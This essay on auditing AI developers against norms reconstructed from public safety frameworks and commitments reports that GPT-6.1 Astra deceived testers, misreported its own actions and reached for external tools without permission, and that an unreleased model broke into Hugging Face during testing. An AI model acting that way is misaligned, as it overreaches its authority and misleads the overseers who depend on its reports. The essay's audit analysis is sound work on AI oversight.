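# Judging AI Developers by Norms Reconstructed from the Public Record

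## Audit criteria and the hidden standards of AI developers

An audit compares what an organisation did with a standard for what it should have done, called the audit criterion. Accountants use accounting rules and food inspectors use a hygiene code, so anyone who doubts their verdict can look up the rule. The companies that build the most capable AI models are harder to audit because most of the detailed rules their staff use to decide that a model is safe enough are unpublished, although the companies do publish policies on the severe risks their models might pose. An outsider who wants to assess such a decision has to work out a criterion, called a reconstructed norm, from public sources such as the company's commitments, expert statements and commission reports.

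### The parts of an audit finding

Suppose a town's food code requires restaurants to keep raw meat at 5 °C or colder. An inspector measures 9 °C in a restaurant's meat refrigerator, gets the same reading an hour later, and writes that the restaurant has broken the code. The 5 °C limit is the criterion, the meat being kept at 9 °C is the condition, the two readings are the evidence, and the statement that the restaurant broke the code is the conclusion. Without the code, the inspector would still have the readings but could conclude nothing from them, because 9 °C is not a fault in itself and is about right for white wine, for example.

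Public auditors in the United States use a slightly different list of the elements of a finding: criteria, condition, cause and effect. The list appears in *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) standards for audits of public money. The cause explains the difference between the condition and the criteria, and the effect is what results from that difference. *Audit Findings*, a training text from Graduate School USA, defines even the condition in terms of the criteria, as the extent to which the organisation meets them. So an auditor without criteria has no cause or effect to report, and arguably no condition either.

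Besides laws, GAO accepts contracts, expected performance, defined business practices and benchmarks as audit criteria. It also recognises a category of misconduct, "abuse", which is judged only by what a prudent person would consider reasonable and necessary business practice. But because GAO considers that judgement subjective, it does not require financial auditors to look for abuse.

For AI systems, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. Their criteria are verifiable or observable conditions, and an auditor must be able to form an unambiguous opinion on each one from the available evidence. Under the international assurance standards they cite, suitable criteria are also relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They also want the criteria to be public and the auditor to have formal access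 to the system, and they note that reviews without adequate access are not conventionally counted as audits. By that usage, someone who judges an AI developer from public documents alone is doing less than an audit. That reviewer still needs unambiguous criteria, if anything more than an auditor does, because a reviewer with no access cannot ask the company what it meant.

### What safety frameworks contain

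An obvious source of criteria is the developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policies appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Publishing a framework was voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice for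 general-purpose AI has related terms.

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise, in which the company describes a dangerous capability, commits to testing for it, and says what it will do if a model has it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

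METR's survey breaks the twelve policies down into nine parts.

| Part of the framework | What the company sets out | Frameworks that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will keep outsiders from stealing the model itself | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | How it will prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
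| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who, inside or outside, oversees the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

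These counts record whether a part is present, not how specific it is. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds and defends them as more flexible while the science is young. xAI introduces its thresholds and metrics as ones it "may utilize", so a reviewer could not find it in breach for not using them, even though it relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which sound easier to audit.

### What developers keep back, and why

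OpenAI's published framework describes the steps of a release decision but not all the standards applied at each step. Before deployment, staff run automated tests on each covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI has set in advance as a sign that the model may have a dangerous capability. The passage that introduces the term gives no levels. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, combines the test results with other evidence in what the company calls a "holistic judgment". If the model has crossed a threshold, staff choose safeguards, and for each safeguard a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold". An appendix gives examples of such assessments, but OpenAI warns that they are not a definitive checklist. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts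 or rejects.

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for major deployments, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise results and safeguards. Even employees may request only a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

Regulators can see more than the public. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. The company describes it as the "publicly available summary" of a Safety and Security Framework, which implies that a longer original exists. OpenAI also mentions an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in the document, but omits the plan's definitions, which staff use to decide whether something counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. OpenAI reports serious incidents to the authorities where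 the law requires it, and decides whether any other outreach is advisable.

OpenAI gives intellectual property and safety as examples of grounds for redaction, and both are real concerns. Test suites are expensive to build, and they lose their value once the questions circulate, because the answers can end up in later models' training data. A precise account of a safeguard helps people who want to get around it. Some of the relevant knowledge is secret by law, and OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Auditors add to the secrecy. Lam and colleagues report that most audits of algorithms stay unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements with the client.

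These reasons justify some omissions much better than others. The details of a filter against bioweapons questions are plainly sensitive, but it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from learning how often a model can misreport its own actions before OpenAI refuses to release it.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) relays a fuller account from the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment testing, which examines whether a system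 follows human intentions. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization", carrying on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to reach external tools or services when that could be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports these as results of two evaluations in which the new model did worse than the old one.

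The public knows what the two tests were about, which way the results went and what the company decided. The press accounts contain no rates and no pass mark. They also leave unclear whether Astra broke a rule against doing worse than its predecessor or whether that comparison only described its results. At least three rules would fit the facts. OpenAI might refuse any model that is more deceptive than the last one, it might have a fixed ceiling on deception, or its leaders might have considered everything together and decided that it was too much. If the next model deceived exactly as often as Astra's predecessor, it would pass under the first rule but could fail under the second.

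OpenAI's published documents narrow this down only a little. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, one claim staff can make for a model's safety is that it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". The Safety Advisory Group assesses how minimal is sufficient. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control that include the ability to deceive, but they describe what a model can do, while the complaint about Astra concerned what it did. OpenAI also calls most of this scale exploratory.

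The documents were also changing. In August 2026 OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In that breach, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. On the day of the Astra news, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which describes the structured arguments for safety that the company thinks developers should write before they continue a frontier training run. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Although that page covers training rather than release, it makes it plausible that part of the standard Astra missed was an unwritten judgement shared by a few people. If so,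 a full release of OpenAI's internal documents would not have revealed it. The cancelled launch is decent evidence that some internal standard exists and can bind the company, but it doesn't give an auditor a criterion for the next case.

### What a reconstructed norm is

A reconstructed norm is an audit criterion that an outsider derives from public commitments, expert statements or commission reports because the organisation's working standard is not available. The literature has no settled name for it. The nearest established term, "critical third-party audit", which Lam and colleagues take from earlier work, refers to a kind of review but does not specify the criteria the reviewer uses.

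The Astra case can show how a reconstructed norm differs from two things that resemble it. An outsider might derive this norm from the *Preparedness Framework*: OpenAI should not release a model with High capability that shows more than minimal deception in tests, unless other safeguards cover the risk. The exception is needed because OpenAI lists low deception as one of several possible arguments. The norm is a claim about what OpenAI can fairly be held to, given what it has published.

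By contrast, "OpenAI's staff block any model that is more deceptive than the last one" is a guess about the internal standard, the rule that staff apply in practice, and it is either true or false. A leaked memo that set a fixed ceiling on deception instead would refute the guess. The memo would not affect the reconstructed norm, but it might show that the company's practice was laxer than its public statements, which an auditor would want to know. Critics who treat the reconstructed norm as the internal standard ("they must have had a rule against this, and they broke it") claim knowledge that they don't have.

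A safety organisation might also decide that no developer should release a model that misreports its actions in more than one task in a thousand. This would be an outside criterion, meaning one that a rater, standards body or regulator chooses, whether or not the company ever accepted it. The organisation has to defend the figure on its merits, whereas someone who proposes a reconstructed norm has to defend a reading of the record, and can be refuted if they misquote a commitment or overlook a later version of it. A reconstructed norm that rests on expert statements is closer to an outside criterion than one that rests on the company's commitments, because it depends less on what the company itself has said.

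### Compliance and adequacy

A reviewer who has a criterion can check whether a company followed its policy (a compliance review) or whether following the policy would keep risk acceptably low (an adequacy review). GAO makes a similar distinction in its list of common causes of a finding, which includes both "poorly designed policies, procedures, or criteria" and incorrect implementation.

Suppose the restaurant's owner has a policy of checking the refrigerator every Monday, and the staff always do. One Tuesday the compressor breaks, and the meat stays warm for six days until the next check. The restaurant followed its policy, but the policy was inadequate. Another owner sets a stricter standard, promising to keep the refrigerator at 2 °C, but runs it at 4 °C. This breaks the promise, though the meat is still fine.

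Something like the Monday check happened at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before it restored limited use. If staff ran every test then on the list, a compliance review of the testing would pass them, but an adequacy review would find that the list missed the failures that mattered. An adequacy reviewer should also give the company some credit, because restricting early use to a small group is itself a safeguard, and here it brought the failures to light.

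The two questions can also have different answers by design. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. A company could meet all of these conditions, and so comply fully, even if the competitor had already raised the risk so far that the result was unsafe.

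Compliance is also easiest for the company that has promised least. A norm reconstructed only from a developer's own commitments has the same gaps as those commitments, so an adequacy review needs an outside judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Expert statements and commission reports are the public sources most likely to provide one.

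## Turning a company's public commitments into testable criteria

Most public commitments by AI companies are too vague to use as audit criteria as written. In 2023, for example, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI developers, one of which included a promise to protect children. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it had kept that promise. To get an answer that others can check, they need indicators, which are narrow, evidence-based questions that each stand for part of the commitment.

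Two works supply most of the method. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments using only what the companies had published. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out how an independent reviewer with access to a company could check whether it follows its safety framework. Together they suggest an order of work:

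1. Collect the documents and save dated copies.
2. Split the text into single commitments.
3. Grade how strongly each one binds the company.
4. Fix who must do what, and by when.
5. Write the indicators.
6. Decide in advance what evidence will suffice.
7. Have at least two people score separately, and measure how far they agree.

Wang and colleagues did not always follow this order, which caused some of the oddities in their results.

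### Collecting the documents and splitting the text

Wang and colleagues started from each company's own blog posts, research papers, model cards (technical descriptions that accompany a model), product policies and safety frameworks. They then used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search service, about what the company had done under each indicator since the beginning of 2023, and they read the pages it linked to. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score by deciding what to publish. The collection stopped at 31 December 2024. Dated copies are worth keeping because companies often withdraw documents or bury them deep in their websites, and a reviewer may later need to show which wording was in force.

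The collection should include any statement of scope. When the first seven companies signed in July 2023, the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope for them to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Read literally, the July commitments don't cover a model that falls short of the 2023 frontier. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, which is sensible but goes beyond what the July signatories agreed to.

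Splitting a commitment into testable criteria mostly means finding its verbs. In one sentence of the seventh commitment, companies promise to protect children, advance privacy and AI safety research, and empower their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues turned this into four indicators and split the other commitments the same way, for a total of 30.

Turning a commitment into criteria can easily lose a small word such as "or". In the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, *or* to include those systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did only one scored 50%. Adobe did the second by extending its existing programme to its image generator, and Amazon, Google, Inflection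 and Meta also did one of the two. If one is enough, as the "or" implies, all five kept the promise, and the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

### Grading how strongly a statement binds

Companies choose their verbs with care, or their lawyers do. A reviewer can sort them into four grades.

| Typical wording | Grade | Example | What a reviewer can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "must", "will", "commit to" | Promise | White House signatories will report their models' capabilities publicly | Whether the company did it |
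| "if X, we will Y" | Conditional promise | OpenAI will halt development of a model at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards | Whether X happened, and then whether Y did |
| "aim to", "expect to" | Intention | Google DeepMind expects its security measures "to evolve substantially" | At most, whether the company tried |
| "may", "can" | Permission | Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" | Nothing, as far as compliance goes |

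The White House text mixes these grades. Companies promised to establish or join a forum for developing safety standards, and the text adds that the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on emerging risks. Wang and colleagues based an indicator on that second clause, and nine of the 16 companies failed it. Those zeros may be disappointing, but they describe the forums the companies had joined, and no company had promised that its forum would facilitate such sharing.

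Company leaders also publish many statements that aren't commitments. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which contains a promise, a piece of advocacy and a description, all about slowing down. But the essay does keep his proposals for legislation under a separate heading from Anthropic's voluntary actions.

Amodei advocates a law that would make every AI company wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage at length. He also thinks that companies "should be required" to assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model. These are claims about what Congress should do. If Anthropic waits 20 days or skips an assessment, it would look foolish, but it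 would not have broken any promise made in those passages.

If a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training before using it in research "aimed at improving future models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and attributes the gap to the pressure to balance safety with investors' demands. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's judgement, but it would be a mistake to find the company non-compliant for missing a 60-day standard when it promised only 14.

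The description is that Anthropic has moved the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls this a delay of "at least six weeks". A reviewer can check whether pretraining really did start in January, but the description doesn't cover what Anthropic will do with the model after that. Amodei does make one conditional promise, to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Only Anthropic knows what would satisfy it, so it is nearly impossible for outsiders to show that the promise has been broken.

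Some sentences fall between the grades. Amodei describes the voluntary actions as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". A reviewer should record that as an intention and check again later, because the formal version may use stronger or weaker wording than the essay.

### Fixing the terms and writing the indicators

The commitment to a 14-day wait specifies an actor, an action and a period, which makes it better than most commitments. A reviewer still has to decide which models advance the frontier, and whether a slightly better version of an existing model counts. The wait begins "after training", but developers train models in stages, and the first stage may end weeks before the last. Research "aimed at improving future models" clearly includes developing a new training algorithm, but it is less clear whether it includes asking the new model to fix a bug in the code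 for the next training run.

A reviewer should settle these points in writing before looking at any evidence. If the text allows several readings, the reviewer should choose the one most favourable to the company that still commits it to something. Otherwise, a finding of breach may show only that the reviewer preferred a different reading. Such disputes are fairly common. The one over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was partly about how to read a conditional clause.

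Indicators for the 14-day wait might run as follows:

- Did Anthropic decide, before training ended, whether the model counted as advancing the frontier?
- Did it record the date on which the last stage of training ended?
- Do its access records show that staff working on future models' capabilities left the model alone for the next 14 days?

Each has a yes-or-no answer, and none requires judging whether the company was "careful". But the answers are in Anthropic's internal records. An outsider would catch only a blatant violation, such as an announcement that the new model had helped to design its successor within a week. So a commitment can be testable in principle even when the public has almost no way to test it. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, is much better placed to check.

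A commitment can also be testable without being important. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates about two months. These numbers come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that even perfect compliance with the 14-day wait would do almost nothing to settle the question of adequacy.

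### Three ways to make a framework measurable

Safety frameworks contain dozens of clauses, many vaguer than the 14-day wait, and a reviewer has to decide how far to translate them into testable criteria. Homewood and colleagues describe three options, but they are meant for a reviewer invited by the company and assume more cooperation than an outsider can expect.

The easiest method is to grade the text as it stands. The reviewer marks each commitment in the framework pass or fail, or uses a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. Readers can follow the result easily because every grade corresponds to a sentence in the published document. But a vague sentence leads to a vague grade that depends heavily on the reviewer. Such a grade also gives the company little help in improving.

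Alternatively, the company can translate the framework into controls, meaning policies, processes or technical measures that change the level of risk. It first writes down objectives, the concrete outcomes that must hold if it is to meet the commitment. Then it lists the controls that serve each objective, designs any that are missing, and puts them into practice before the review begins. The reviewer tests a random sample. Homewood and colleagues give a mock objective, that a model's safety case (the structured argument that it is safe) should remain accurate after deployment, and support it with five controls:

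- two team members are designated safety-case monitors;
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- the company reviews its threat model every quarter;
- staff hold a check-in meeting on the safety case after each release.

Each control gets a yes or a no. Staff find controls easier to follow than general principles, and auditors in finance and technology have long experience with them. But designing them is expensive, particularly if the company hires a professional services firm, and the company may have to revise them for each new review. Rigid controls can also slow a company down when a new kind of risk appears. And controls are fairly indirect evidence that the company has met the objective. In the example, a company could answer yes five times while its safety case was out of date, if nobody at the meetings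 noticed.

The third option is to translate the framework into processes and grade how mature each one is. Homewood and colleagues adapt a five-level scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors and apply it to a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds. At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting. At level 2, it has a documented process that it repeats, for example every quarter. At level 3, it carries out the process consistently and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level 4, it also tracks how accurate its forecasts were, and at level 5, it consistently forecasts as well as the best human forecasters. The usual target is level 3, and a company that reaches its target complies.

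A maturity scale suits complex processes and shows a company which part of a process to improve. But it takes a lot of resources to build and maintain, and it can favour continuous improvement of procedures over a single fix that would solve the problem. Reviewers seldom use such scales to judge compliance, and Homewood and colleagues leave them out of the three packages they recommend. Their minimalist package grades the text as it stands, and the two more demanding ones use controls.

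An outsider can do the first of these without anyone's permission. The second requires more care, even though a list of controls looks more objective. Suppose a reviewer decides that a company that promised an accurate safety case must review its threat model every quarter, but the company prefers automated monitoring that raises an alarm within the hour. If the reviewer marks the company down for the missing review, they are applying an outside criterion rather than the company's own commitment, and they have to defend that criterion themselves.

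### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, each of which, like a control, has a yes-or-no answer. A company got a 1 if they found public documents showing that it satisfied the indicator, and a 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13.3%.

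| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarks and records of origin for AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
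| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Model-weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment in Wang and colleagues' paper, but they report two figures for it because they score Palantir differently in two places. The introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies with a score of zero, which gives a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%. The table of scores gives Palantir all three points, which raises the total to 11, or 23%.

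The six highest scores belong to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They average 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Part of that gap comes from scoring membership itself. Amazon and Anthropic, for instance, each earned two points for belonging to the Forum, because Wang and colleagues accepted membership as evidence that a company shares information with others. Two points out of 30 is about 7 percentage points, so most of the 33-point gap has some other cause. Forum members might have better practices, or more staff to write about them.

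On the vaguest indicators, Wang and colleagues gave a company a 1 for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if it did something contradictory elsewhere, so a 1 does not mean that the company did well. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from detection. Other indicators were strict, and no company passed the one on helping citizens to understand AI. About 1,000 Americans had helped Anthropic to draft principles for an AI system, but Wang and colleagues decided that this exercise collected the public's views without educating anyone.

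### What missing evidence shows

The most important scoring rule is that a company gets zero on any criterion for which it has disclosed nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, so a company may have kept the other seven without any public evidence of it. They defend the rule by arguing that the commitments were high-profile and public, and that the companies say they favour transparency.

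Whether a zero measures conduct or disclosure depends on how likely a company that complied would be to publish evidence of it. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that a company runs a bug bounty for its models, and assumes that nine in ten companies with a bounty would mention it publicly, since a bounty is of little use if nobody knows about it. If a thorough search finds nothing, the chance drops to 9%. By contrast, companies have reasons to keep quiet about programmes for detecting insider threats. If only three in ten companies with such a programme would mention it, finding nothing lowers the chance from 50% to just 41%. The figures are invented, but a zero is much better evidence about conduct for bounties than for insider threats, where it mostly reflects what the company chose to publish. A zero for public reporting measures conduct directly, because the commitment is to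 publish.

Stability AI's results show how much a score can depend on counting missing evidence as a zero. The company scored 11 out of 30, or 37%. For 13 of its 19 zeros, the only justification is that the search found no relevant evidence. Six of those 13 cover things a company can hardly do in secret: three kinds of public report, two kinds of bounty and public education. The other seven, including all three indicators on model-weight security, cover things Stability AI could have done without telling anyone. If it had done all seven, its score would be 60%, so public documents can only place its score between 37% and 60%.

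Wang and colleagues automatically give a company a 1 on any indicator that does not apply to it. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it received full marks for watermarking, as did many other companies, which helps explain the 92% average. Leaving such indicators out of the total would be better. Anthropic's score would then fall from 80% to 77%, and companies with fewer points elsewhere would lose more.

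The harsh rule still has some merit, because without a penalty for silence, a company could protect its score by publishing less. Wang and colleagues also note that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security with public documents, so some disclosure must be compatible with keeping secrets. But the rule justifies concluding only that the company has not shown that it kept its promise. Homewood and colleagues allow reviewers to report that they cannot determine compliance for lack of information, and an outsider should use that third answer freely. The rate of such answers is also worth publishing.

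The evidence a company publishes also needs some caution. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A rule that scores silence as failure and a company's own account as success will favour companies that write a lot.

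All this is easier to settle before scoring than after. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria during scoring, when they noticed they disagreed. That is a natural way to discover what a criterion has to cover, but by then the scorers know the companies' records and may shape the rule to fit a result that seems right. It is safer to try the draft rules on two or three companies, fix the rules, and then score the rest, while someone new rescores the trial companies.

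### Measuring agreement between scorers

Two members of Wang's team independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, each giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), which the team describes as substantial agreement. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

Raw percentages of this kind can mislead because two people will often agree by luck. If both say yes nearly all the time, they will agree nearly all the time, even if neither has read the documents. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

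alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the share of indicators on which the two scorers differ. The expected disagreement is the chance that two scores drawn at random from their pooled scores would differ. Alpha is 1 when the scorers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

Suppose two scorers judge one company on ten indicators. They both say yes to five, both say no to three, and split on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Together they give 20 scores, 12 yes and 8 no. If two of these scores are drawn at random without replacement, the chance that they differ is 2 × (12/20) × (8/19), or about 0.505. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or about 0.60.

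Now suppose that they both say yes to eight indicators and again split on two. They still agree on 80%, but their 20 answers now include 18 yes and 2 no. The chance of drawing one of each is only about 0.19, and alpha comes to about −0.06. Their agreement is slightly worse than chance, so these scores give no evidence that they can tell a good company from a bad one.

Wang and colleagues report raw agreement but not Krippendorff's alpha. The raw figure is enough to calculate an upper limit for alpha. With two scorers and yes-or-no answers, expected disagreement is highest when yes and no are equally common, at almost exactly one half. The observed disagreement was 117 out of 480, or 0.244, so alpha was at most about 0.51. Krippendorff suggests relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, the initial scores were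 not reliable enough to rank companies that finished close together, although they could hardly have put Apple ahead of OpenAI.

The discussion afterwards presumably improved the scores, but we don't know by how much, because the team had only one set of final scores and nothing to compare it with. To find out, two new people could apply the final criteria, which Wang and colleagues published. The disagreement came mainly from the ambiguous wording of the commitments, and tighter indicators should help with that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' frameworks against a detailed rubric, reports the same difficulty and addresses it partly by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

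Alpha also doesn't detect errors in the indicator itself. If an indicator leaves out the "or" in the original commitment, two scorers who use it will reach the same wrong conclusion about Adobe, and their agreement will be perfect.

### A clause from Anthropic's framework

In the 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions" on its capability and safeguards assessments. Homewood and colleagues cite the clause as an example of wording that is hard to review. A reviewer would begin by saving that version of the framework and anything Anthropic published about the model under review.

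The clause has two parts, since Anthropic could consult outsiders about whether a model is dangerous, whether its safeguards are good enough, or both. The verb is "may", so both parts are permissions, and Anthropic complies even if it consults no one. A critic who discovered that it had consulted no one would have learned something interesting about the company but would have no breach to report. A compliance reviewer should therefore stop here, at the third step, rather than write an indicator that treats the permission as a promise.

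Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies replace such clauses with if-then commitments that state what would trigger a consultation. Suppose Anthropic adopted this invented commitment: "If a model crosses a capability threshold, we will obtain written comments from at least two outside experts before the final decision on its safeguards." The actor is Anthropic, the action is obtaining the comments, and the deadline is the final decision. The reviewer would still have to define "outside", perhaps by excluding anyone Anthropic has employed in the past two years. That definition would be the reviewer's own, and others could challenge it.

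The clause yields three indicators: whether the model crossed a threshold, whether at least two outside experts commented in writing, and whether they did so before the final decision. As evidence, the reviewer might accept a dated account in the model's system card (the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model) or a signed statement from the experts. General thanks to "external partners" would not be enough. If Anthropic published nothing on the matter, the answer would be "cannot determine", because the clause commits Anthropic to consulting experts but not to publicising the consultation.

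Two people then score the indicators. Imagine that Anthropic reports in the system card that the model crossed a threshold, and thanks two named biologists for their written comments on the safeguards, without saying when the comments arrived. Both scorers answer yes to the first two indicators. On the third, one answers "cannot determine". The other answers yes, reasoning that the card came out on the day of the release, so the comments must have arrived before then. But Anthropic could have made its decision a week before the release and collected the comments in between. The evidence rule should have specified whether an inference from the release date counts, and the scorers should fix this gap for every company before they settle Anthropic's score.

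An adequacy reviewer can still use the original "may" clause to ask whether a framework that leaves outside advice optional is good enough for models this dangerous.

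## Which version of a commitment counts

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, and published no account of the change. A reviewer who judged the coding model by the new text would find no numerical limit that it could have broken.

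An auditor who uses only the current text of a commitment accepts every past weakening of it. Dated copies show what the company used to promise, but the auditor still has to decide which version to judge the company against.

### Three rules and a late revision

An auditor could use the text in force when the company acted, the text in force when it made the promise, or the strongest text it ever published. The choice matters most when a company revises its framework shortly before a release, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 included a security standard against theft of the model's weights, which already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under a government's control. On 14 May, in what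 Anthropic describes as a minor revision, version 2.2 widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Later that month Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

Suppose the developer's security would have stopped outside criminals but not a skilled employee acting alone. This is plausible. Karnofsky (2026), who later led a rewrite of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people disagreed about whether ASL-3 was meant to stop such employees, and thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

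If the auditor uses the text in force when Anthropic acted, Anthropic passes. This standard is fair to the staff, who can only follow the policy they have, but it also lets a company pass any test by changing the rule the day before it acts.

If the auditor uses the text in force when Anthropic made the promise, Anthropic fails. This rule protects people who relied on the promise, for example by taking a job at the company. But it is hard to say when Anthropic made the promise, because the company had published three earlier versions since September 2023. The rule would also hold a company that had strengthened its promise only to the weaker original.

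Anthropic also fails if the auditor uses the strongest text it ever published. A company can't get around this rule with a late amendment, but the strongest wordings of different clauses may come from different versions, so the auditor could enforce a policy that the company never adopted. The rule would also make mistakes permanent, and companies would soon learn to publish weaker commitments at first.

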